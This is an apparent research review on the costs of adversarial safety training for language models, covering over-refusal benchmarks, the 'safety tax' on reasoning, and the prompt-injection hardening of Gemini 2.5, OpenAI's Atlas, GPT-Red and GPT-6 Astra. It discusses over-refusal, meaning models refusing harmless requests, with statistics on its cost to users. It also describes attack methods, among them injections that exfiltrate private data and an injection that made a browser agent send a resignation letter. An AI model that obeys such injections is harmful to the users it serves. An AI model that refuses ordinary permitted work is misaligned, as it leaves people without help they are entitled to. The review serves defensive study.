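The benchmark results for Active Attacks, the method that keeps retraining its source model, are therefore weak evidence that hardened refusals do little harm to a model's usefulness. Yun and colleagues tested the small Qwen model on six benchmarks before and after training on the collected prompts. Five scores rose, by 0.4 to 3.2 points, and one fell by 0.6. But they report no over-refusal test, give no benchmark scores for the nine larger models they trained on the same prompts, and describe no harmless prompts in the training mix. Some of the "attacks"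 their method found were harmless, including the question about treating tetanus, a request for ways to keep other people off one's own network, and a question about Spanish law on assault.

### How to measure over-refusal

A direct test uses prompts that sound dangerous but are safe, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. XSTest, the best-known collection, has 250 of them. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) gave XSTest and newer collections to six commercial models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in August 2026, and counted a response as a refusal only if two judge models from other companies agreed.

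| Collection | Prompts | Lowest refusal rate | Highest refusal rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| XSTest, harmless | 250 | 0.4% | 2.8% |
| OR-Bench-Hard, harmless | 1,319 | 6.2% | 32.8% |
| FalseReject, harmless | 1,187 | 15.2% | 45.2% |
| HarmBench, harmful | 191 | 59.7% | 98.4% |

These models now score almost the same on XSTest, so a developer who tests a new commercial model only on XSTest could miss a large rise in over-refusal. The models still differ widely on the two newer collections. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest refusal rate on both and also refused more harmful requests than any of the others, while Claude Opus 5 had the lowest refusal rates on OR-Bench-Hard and HarmBench.

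Those figures include only refusals the models wrote themselves. A separate classifier blocked another 17.4% of the OR-Bench-Hard prompts sent to Opus 5, nearly three times as many as the model refused. Retraining the model would not remove those blocks, so a tester has to count them separately.

Searching for refusal phrases can make a model's refusal rate look too high or too low. Across all the prompts in Jordan's test, including harmful ones, a phrase search put GPT-5 mini's refusal rate at 32.8%, while the judges put it at 20.9%. The search overcounted because the model often opens with a refusal phrase and then answers. For Opus 5, which refuses more conversationally, the search found 7.0% and the judges 11.5%.

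*Discern Truth from Falsehood* instead measures the total probability that the model gives to a list of refusal openings:

$$P_{\text{refuse}}(x)=\sum_{y\in\mathcal{S}}\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt and $\mathcal{S}$ is the list. This measure can reveal a shift towards refusal before any sampled answer is a refusal. But it still depends on the list, which includes "No," even though an honest answer to a harmless question can start that way.

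Refusals also differ in severity. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) uses a five-grade scale that runs from a direct answer, through partial help and a plain refusal, to a response that lectures the user and rejects even safe related requests. A yes-or-no count treats a plain refusal the same as the harshest kind and may miss partial help.

### Over-refusal after adversarial training

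Hu and colleagues measured knowledge and over-refusal when they tested DAT, which combines diffusion-model prompts with embedding attacks. The table shows their results for Llama 3 8B, in percent.

| Training | MMLU score | XSTest prompts answered |
|---|---:|---:|
| Original model | 63.8 | 66.0 |
| Diffusion prompts only | 64.4 | 53.6 |
| Embedding attacks | 63.7 | 46.4 |
| Latent adversarial training | 61.9 | 44.4 |
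| MixAT with GCG strings | 61.2 | 45.6 |
| DAT | 63.9 | 46.4 |

DAT left the MMLU score unchanged, but the share of XSTest prompts the model answered fell by almost 20 points. On Qwen2.5 14B, that share fell from 74.8% to 46.4%, while MMLU fell by only 1.6 points.

Training on the diffusion prompts alone, without in-loop attacks, lowered the model's XSTest score by 12.4 points. Of these defences, it reduced performance on harmless requests the least, but it protected the model far less than DAT did. Raising the number of diffusion prompts from 1 to 16 per behaviour made DAT more robust without a clear change in over-refusal, so most of DAT's additional over-refusal probably came from the embedding attacks.

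Yu and colleagues found much smaller losses with their method, which removes the refusal direction during training. XSTest compliance rose by 0.4 points for Llama 3 and fell by 0.5 for Gemma and 4.0 for Mistral. Ordinary refusal training lowered Mistral's compliance by the same 4.0 points, so removing the refusal direction caused no further loss there. MMLU scores changed by at most 0.7 points in any of the three models.

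But the two studies are not comparable, because the original Llama 3 8B scored 97.2% on XSTest in Yu and colleagues' test and 66.0% in Hu and colleagues'. Yu and colleagues also included 150 XSTest prompts in their training data and tested on 100 others. Their result shows that a model can learn to answer that kind of prompt, but it is weaker evidence about other kinds of harmless prompts.

### The tax on reasoning

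Safety training can do more damage to reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines the change in reasoning performance as

$$\Delta_r = J_r(\theta) - J_r(\theta_0),$$

where $J_r$ is the model's reasoning performance, $\theta_0$ stands for its weights before safety training and $\theta$ for its weights afterwards. If $\Delta_r$ is negative, the size of the drop is the "safety tax". *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) uses the term for any loss of general performance, and notes that the known remedies reduce the loss but leave a little of it.

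*Safety Tax* (2025), which named the effect, reports that training on direct refusals lowered the reasoning accuracy of two models by 15.2 and 14.6 points. Training on safety examples that included reasoning lowered accuracy less but also restored less safety.

One explanation for the loss of reasoning accuracy is that the training refusals were not in the model's own style. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) rewrites safety data from people or another model to resemble what the target model would write. Training on the rewritten data instead of the original improved average reasoning accuracy by 30.2% for one collection of direct refusals and 21.2% for another safety collection. The more the data differed from the target's own style, the more reasoning accuracy fell.

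These experiments concern safety training in general, not adversarial training, but they suggest that a developer who borrows attack prompts should not also borrow the refusals. Yun and colleagues had each target model generate its own refusals. Wang and colleagues studied one forbidden topic and paired every attack with the same stock sentence. Neither group tested a reasoning model, so it is unknown how much capability such a model would lose from training on borrowed attacks.

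### Harmless prompts in the training mix

Developers limit over-refusal mainly by adding harmless prompts with helpful answers. Wang and colleagues' experiment is a useful test of this because most of its attacks came from other models. They collected jailbreaks that worked on 14 models, including versions of Claude, Gemini, GPT-4 and Llama 2, as well as the target, GPT-3.5 Turbo. They then mixed the jailbreaks with three kinds of harmless data:

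- ordinary instructions
- ordinary instructions reworded with persuasion techniques, so that they resemble jailbreaks
- near-copies of the attacks, which GPT-4 had made harmless by changing as few words as possible

The table shows the number of examples in each of the three versions. The last two columns give the success rate of about 12,000 test attacks built with the same benchmark and the share of harmless test prompts the model refused.

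| Version | Attacks | Ordinary instructions | Persuasive rewordings | Near-copies | Attack success | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 11% attack data | 2,200 | 10,000 | 4,000 | 2,200 | 1.7% | 2.0% |
| 15% attack data | 3,700 | 13,300 | 3,700 | 3,700 | 0.55% | 2.7% |
| 16% attack data | 3,700 | 16,200 | 1,900 | 1,900 | 0.39% | 4.3% |

The last two versions were trained on the same number of attacks and almost the same amount of harmless data. The main difference is that the 16% version had about half as many harmless prompts that resemble attacks. It refused 4.3% of harmless prompts, compared with 2.7% for the other version, but it was also the only version that withstood the optimised strings in the bomb-making tests. Training on harmless lookalikes seems to have made the model refuse less readily, which helped both ordinary users and some attackers. This is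 only suggestive, because each version was trained only once, and Wang and colleagues do not give the original model's refusal rate on the harmless prompts.

Training on harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones does not always weaken a defence. In the WildJailbreak experiments, the model trained on all four kinds of prompt, including harmless ones, resisted jailbreaks about as well as the other models or better.

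A developer can also change the training objective. Hu and colleagues varied the weight of the term that keeps the model close to its original behaviour on ordinary prompts. At settings where DAT answered almost as many XSTest prompts as the original model, it lost some of its lead in robustness but still resisted diffusion prompts about as well as earlier methods did at their normal settings. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* applies the idea to reinforcement learning, where the reward on a harmless prompt is the average of a helpfulness score and a judge's score for not refusing.

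### When attacks are rare

A small rise in over-refusal can affect far more requests than the attacks it prevents, because most requests are harmless. Let $q$ be the share of requests that are attacks, $\Delta s$ the fall in the attack success rate, and $\Delta r$ the rise in the refusal rate on harmless requests. The number of extra refusals for each attack prevented is

$$\frac{(1-q)\,\Delta r}{q\,\Delta s}.$$

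Wang and colleagues' version with 16% attack data has an attack success rate 1.31 points lower than the version with 11%, but its refusal rate on harmless prompts is 2.3 points higher. If one in a thousand requests is a jailbreak attempt, a rate assumed here rather than measured, a service that receives a million requests a day gets 1,000 attempts.

In a million requests that include 1,000 attacks, the stricter version stops about 13 more attacks and wrongly refuses about 23,000 more harmless requests, or roughly 1,750 extra wrongful refusals for each extra attack stopped. The number of extra wrongful refusals would equal the number of extra attacks stopped only if 64% of all requests were attacks.

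The example probably exaggerates the number of refusals, because about two thirds of the harmless test prompts were persuasive rewordings, which are rare in ordinary use. Even if the true rise were a tenth as large, the training would still cause about 175 extra refusals per attack prevented.

A successful attack can do much more harm than a needless refusal, so counting requests isn't enough to decide which version is better. The stricter version is worth having if preventing one attack matters more than needlessly refusing 1,750 users (or 175). That may well be true if the attack would produce usable bomb-making instructions, but it is hard to believe if it would produce an insult. Over-refusal is therefore easier to justify for a few dangerous topics than for everything a developer would prefer the model not to say.

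### Computation

For images, borrowing attacks saves computation mostly when the developer trains more than once. If $T$ is the time for one pass through the data with ordinary adversarial training, Sitawarin and colleagues estimate that $N$ passes of PubDef take

$$16T + 0.2NT.$$

Generating the attacks takes $16T$. With 50 passes, PubDef takes $26T$ and ordinary adversarial training takes $50T$. A second classifier can reuse the attacks, so training it takes only $10T$.

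For language models, how much computation borrowed attacks save depends on the training method they replace. Xhonneux and colleagues estimate that R2D2, which searches for attack strings during training, needs about 166 million forward and backward passes, so avoiding that search saves a great deal. Their own method, which trains on embedding attacks, needs only 234,000, so there is far less to save.

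By their count, each update uses 54 forward passes on harmless examples, 16 to train on eight harmful examples and 80 to compute the attacks, with the same number of backward passes. A fixed attack set would avoid the attack computation, saving only 53% of a training run that already takes little compute. The share is this low because they use seven harmless examples for every harmful one. In the version with no harmless data, attacks account for 83% of the passes.

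A fixed attack set would save even less with Yu and colleagues' method, about a fifth of the passes, because the method adds an average of only half a forward pass per step to ordinary refusal training.

Borrowed attacks also take time to produce. Active Attacks ran for almost 24 hours against one small source model. Yun and colleagues trained nine other models on the results, which works out to about 2.7 hours for each. Downloading a public collection avoids this work, except for testing which prompts succeed against the target.

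## Adversarial training in deployed assistants

Google DeepMind and OpenAI have described how they train commercial models on automated attacks. Most of this work concerns prompt injection rather than jailbreaks, so it is only indirect evidence about refusals. It does show where the two companies get their training attacks and how well the trained models resist new ones.

### Gemini 2.5

Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, describe how Google DeepMind trained Gemini 2.5 to resist attackers who want a user's private data. In a typical test, the model reads a hidden instruction while doing a task, and the attack succeeds if the model uses one of its tools to send the attacker the user's passport number. The researchers built their training set in three steps:

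1. They created many conversations in which the model uses tools such as email, with invented private data.
2. They ran three attack algorithms to find injections that worked. TAP and Actor Critic write ordinary language, while Beam Search builds strings of random tokens. A fourth method used the results to generate thousands more.
3. They ran each successful attack again with a warning in the prompt, and kept the answers in which the model ignored the injection and did what the user had asked.

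Google DeepMind used these answers for supervised fine-tuning and added reinforcement learning, which needs no ready-made answers.

When they describe the training set, Shi and colleagues do not say which version of Gemini the algorithms attacked. If it was Gemini 2.0, which they used to test other defences, the training attacks were developed against the predecessor of the model being trained, and if it was an early version of Gemini 2.5, they were developed against that model itself. The three steps produce a fixed set of attacks, though Google DeepMind keeps running the attack algorithms on new versions of Gemini.

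To test the result, the researchers ran the three algorithms again against both models. The training data included attacks that misuse the email tool but none that misuse the calendar tool. The table gives attack success rates in percent, with no other safeguards in place.

| Attack | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| TAP | 99.8 | 53.6 | 100 | 94.6 |
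| Actor Critic | 66.2 | 40.8 | 96.8 | 59.6 |
| Beam Search | 74.8 | 4.2 | 98.6 | 0 |

The average of the six rates fell from 89.4% to 42.1%. (Shi and colleagues call this a 47% reduction, meaning percentage points.) The test held out a tool from training but no attack methods. TAP still succeeded almost every time with the calendar tool, even though it had helped produce the training attacks.

Gemini 2.5 appeared much more robust against old attacks. Before running the new searches, Shi and colleagues tried 1,799 prompts with injections optimised on Gemini 2.0, using five tools absent from the training data. The success rate was 92% on Gemini 2.0 and 18% on Gemini 2.5. They acknowledge that they would have overestimated Gemini 2.5's robustness if they had stopped there.

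Beam Search failed completely with the calendar tool, but this result may also overstate Gemini 2.5's robustness. When the researchers tested eight other defences on Gemini 2.0, attacks optimised against the defended model did worse than those optimised against the undefended one in 8 of 24 cases. They suspect an effect like gradient masking, but do not report whether Beam Search had the same problem with Gemini 2.5.

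The two Gemini models differ in much more than adversarial training. Shi and colleagues think the newer model's greater ability may partly explain why attacks in ordinary language still worked so well, because a model that follows instructions better can also be easier to hijack.

### OpenAI's browser agent

OpenAI retrains on attacks aimed at its current system. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes the process for Atlas, a browser whose agent can read pages, click and type for the user.

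The attacker is a language model that OpenAI trained by reinforcement learning. It drafts a prompt injection and sends it to a simulator, which runs the browser agent and returns the agent's full reasoning and actions. The attacker uses these to revise the draft, and repeats the process several times before choosing a final version. This gives it an advantage over outside attackers, who cannot see the agent's reasoning. One of the attacker's emails made the agent send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive when the user had asked for an out-of-office reply.

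When the attacker discovers a new class of attack, OpenAI trains an updated agent, focusing on the attacks the current agent fails to resist. The training attacks change from round to round, as they do in Active Attacks. By December 2025, one such round had produced a new model for all Atlas users.

But OpenAI gives no success rates from before and after the update, and no results on attacks held out of training. It also strengthened the safeguards around the model in the same update. We can learn from the account how one company renews its training attacks, but not how much the training helped.

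### GPT-Red

Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, describe a much larger attacker, which OpenAI built from GPT-5.5 and trained with about as much computation as it spends on reinforcement learning for a production model. GPT-Red learns by playing against defender models that are learning at the same time:

1. OpenAI's training program picks a task, a defender and a place where the attacker may write, such as a single search result.
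2. GPT-Red receives a goal, such as stealing a password, and tries out drafts on the defender.
3. Automatic checks reject a final attack that breaks the rules, for instance by changing something a real attacker could not reach.
4. The defender does its task with the attack in place. GPT-Red earns a reward if it reaches its goal, and the defender earns one for resisting and finishing the task.
5. The program updates both models.

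In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often ended up using only a few strategies. Adding defenders with different strengths made it look for each one's weaknesses. When the researchers trained an early version of the attacker against nine frozen models, attacks found on one did not always work on the other eight. This suggests that using more defenders can make training attacks more varied, but the researchers did not measure how the number of defenders affects a model trained on those attacks.

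The researchers compared three ways of producing the attacks by training a smaller GPT-5 model against a fixed attacker, a fixed attacker that could test its drafts on the model, and an attacker that was itself learning. The learning attacker produced the fastest improvement and the most robust model. The test used new direct prompt injections, in which a user tries to override the developer's instructions, such as an order never to reveal a PIN.

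### What GPT-Red did for GPT-5.6

OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on injections written by GPT-Red. Because GPT-Red had practised on earlier models, up to GPT-5.5, this is the closest known counterpart to ensemble adversarial training in a commercial assistant. Wallace and colleagues do not say whether GPT-Red could adapt its attacks as GPT-5.6 learned. OpenAI has updated the attacker between models. It has used earlier versions of GPT-Red since GPT-5.2 according to the paper, or since GPT-5.3 according to the company's announcement.

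The researchers held out several kinds of attack:

- **Stronger attacks.** They ranked GPT-Red's injections by how often they worked on a defender model, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half.
- **New tasks.** They kept back one dataset from each area, such as web search, and all tasks in which an agent writes software.
- **New searches.** They let GPT-Red attack GPT-5.6 directly in scenarios from a public competition.
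- **Human attacks.** They replayed injections that people had written for that competition.

GPT-5.6 came to resist more than half of the attacks in every test of the first two kinds, and 89% in the best case. The new searches succeeded in under 4% of attempts. None of the human attacks worked, although the automatic grader wrongly counted one as a success.

These results are better than Gemini 2.5's and cover a wider range of tests. However, GPT-Red supplied both the training attacks and most of the test attacks, and the people in the competition had not adapted their attacks to GPT-5.6. The human attacks were probably an easy test, because OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-Red* (2026), reports that people found working attacks against GPT-5.1 in 13% of the scenarios, while GPT-Red found them in 84%.

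Among direct injections, the largest gain was against text that imitates the model's own reasoning, where resistance rose from 5.2% in GPT-5.1 to 95.9% in GPT-5.6. The GPT-5.6 Sol version failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections overall. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) points out that attacks arriving through tools and outside content succeed more often.

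OpenAI continued the approach with GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the share of indirect injections that failed in OpenAI's own GPT-Red tests rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, so the attacks' success rate fell by a factor of about 18. The security company Gray Swan tested the models with 1,810 attacks from its own competitions. The chance that at least one of 15 attempts works fell from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 8.5% for Astra, a factor of about three.

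The two tests measure different things, but a smaller gain against outside attacks is consistent with the training working best against attacks like GPT-Red's. Gray Swan also tested a version of Astra with safeguards switched on, so the safeguards may account for some of the improvement.

### Results that bear on refusals

GPT-Red also learned to write jailbreaks, and it received a higher reward the closer the defender's answer came to a fully harmful one. But Wallace and colleagues note that it was trained less on jailbreaks than on prompt injections, and they describe the attacks used to train GPT-5.6 as prompt injections.

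That training did not visibly improve GPT-5.6's refusals. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for the versions released in August, describes a test in which attackers adapt to the model's answers over several turns. With some of the production safeguards removed, GPT-5.6 performed about as well as its recent predecessors. OpenAI calls these results directional because it is still revising the test. It also ran its safety tests at the lowest reasoning settings, while Wallace and colleagues used high ones, which may partly explain the contrast with the prompt injection results.

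Astra provides more direct evidence about refusals. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also had high refusal rates on the system card's fixed set of jailbreaks about biology, violence and cybersecurity. Attacker models such as GPT-Red wrote these prompts to break earlier GPT models, and half came from an attacker that supplied none of Astra's training data.

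This detail implies that other attacker models supplied jailbreaks for training. The system card does not identify which models those attackers developed the jailbreaks against or explain whether OpenAI updated the jailbreaks during Astra's training, so we cannot tell how much of the training relied on attacks against other models.

As OpenAI acknowledges, earlier models should do badly on prompts designed to break them. If the cybersecurity tests used such prompts too, the 32.5-point gap overstates Astra's advantage against new attacks.

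The multi-turn test is more convincing because its attackers adapt to Astra's answers and, according to OpenAI, are quite different from the ones used in training. For a budget of $n$ attempts, the model passes only if it gives no harmful help in any of them. Astra did better than earlier models, which is the best evidence from a deployed assistant that training on automated jailbreaks can help against new attackers.

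OpenAI also reports that Astra refuses fewer harmless requests than GPT-5.6 and GPT-5.5 while handling harmful ones more safely. In the academic experiments with in-loop attacks, most models became more likely to refuse harmless prompts. Astra's result shows that a developer can avoid this trade-off, but it is unclear how, because Astra's training changed in many other ways and OpenAI mentions new robustness techniques without describing them.

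### The model and the safeguards around it

A commercial assistant may block a harmful request because the model itself refuses, because instructions the company added to the prompt make the model more careful, or because a separate classifier stops the exchange. Only the first is direct evidence of how adversarial training has affected the model.

Shi and colleagues measured the effect of an added instruction on Gemini. They followed the untrusted text with a warning against exposing private information, then ran TAP against the whole system in the calendar test. The table gives success rates in percent.

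| Model | Without the warning | With the warning |
|---|---:|---:|
| Gemini 2.0 | 100 | 10.8 |
| Gemini 2.5, adversarially trained | 94.6 | 6.2 |

In this test, a one-paragraph warning helped far more than the training, though combining them worked best. The warning has a drawback that the table does not show, because users sometimes want an assistant to share private information with someone they trust.

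*Path to Astra* explains that for GPT-5.6, OpenAI mainly countered cybersecurity misuse by strengthening the safeguards around the model, including classifiers that read its internal states. For Astra, OpenAI worked more on the model's own refusals. This fits the jailbreak results, in which GPT-5.6 was no more resistant than its predecessors but Astra was more resistant.

Anthropic's Claude models also rely on several layers of defense. In its system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports that the safety instructions on its chat site improved how the model handled harmful requests. They also helped Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic found gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. For Claude Fable 5, Anthropic added classifiers that detect and block dangerous cybersecurity uses.

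Claude has become more resistant to prompt injection. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result so far on a Gray Swan benchmark and that Claude Sonnet 5 was more robust than Sonnet 4.6. But we cannot tell from these scores who or what wrote the training attacks, and therefore whether attacks from other models helped.

Safeguards around a model can also hide failures in the model's own refusals. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests that the biosecurity organisation ran before OpenAI released the model in November. With the biological classifiers switched off, an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra rarely refused requests for help with evading biological screening, although GPT-6 Astra had refused in the same kind of test. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied an updated version that refused every such request. The versions with full production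 safeguards had refused throughout, so a tester with access only to those would not have noticed the failure.
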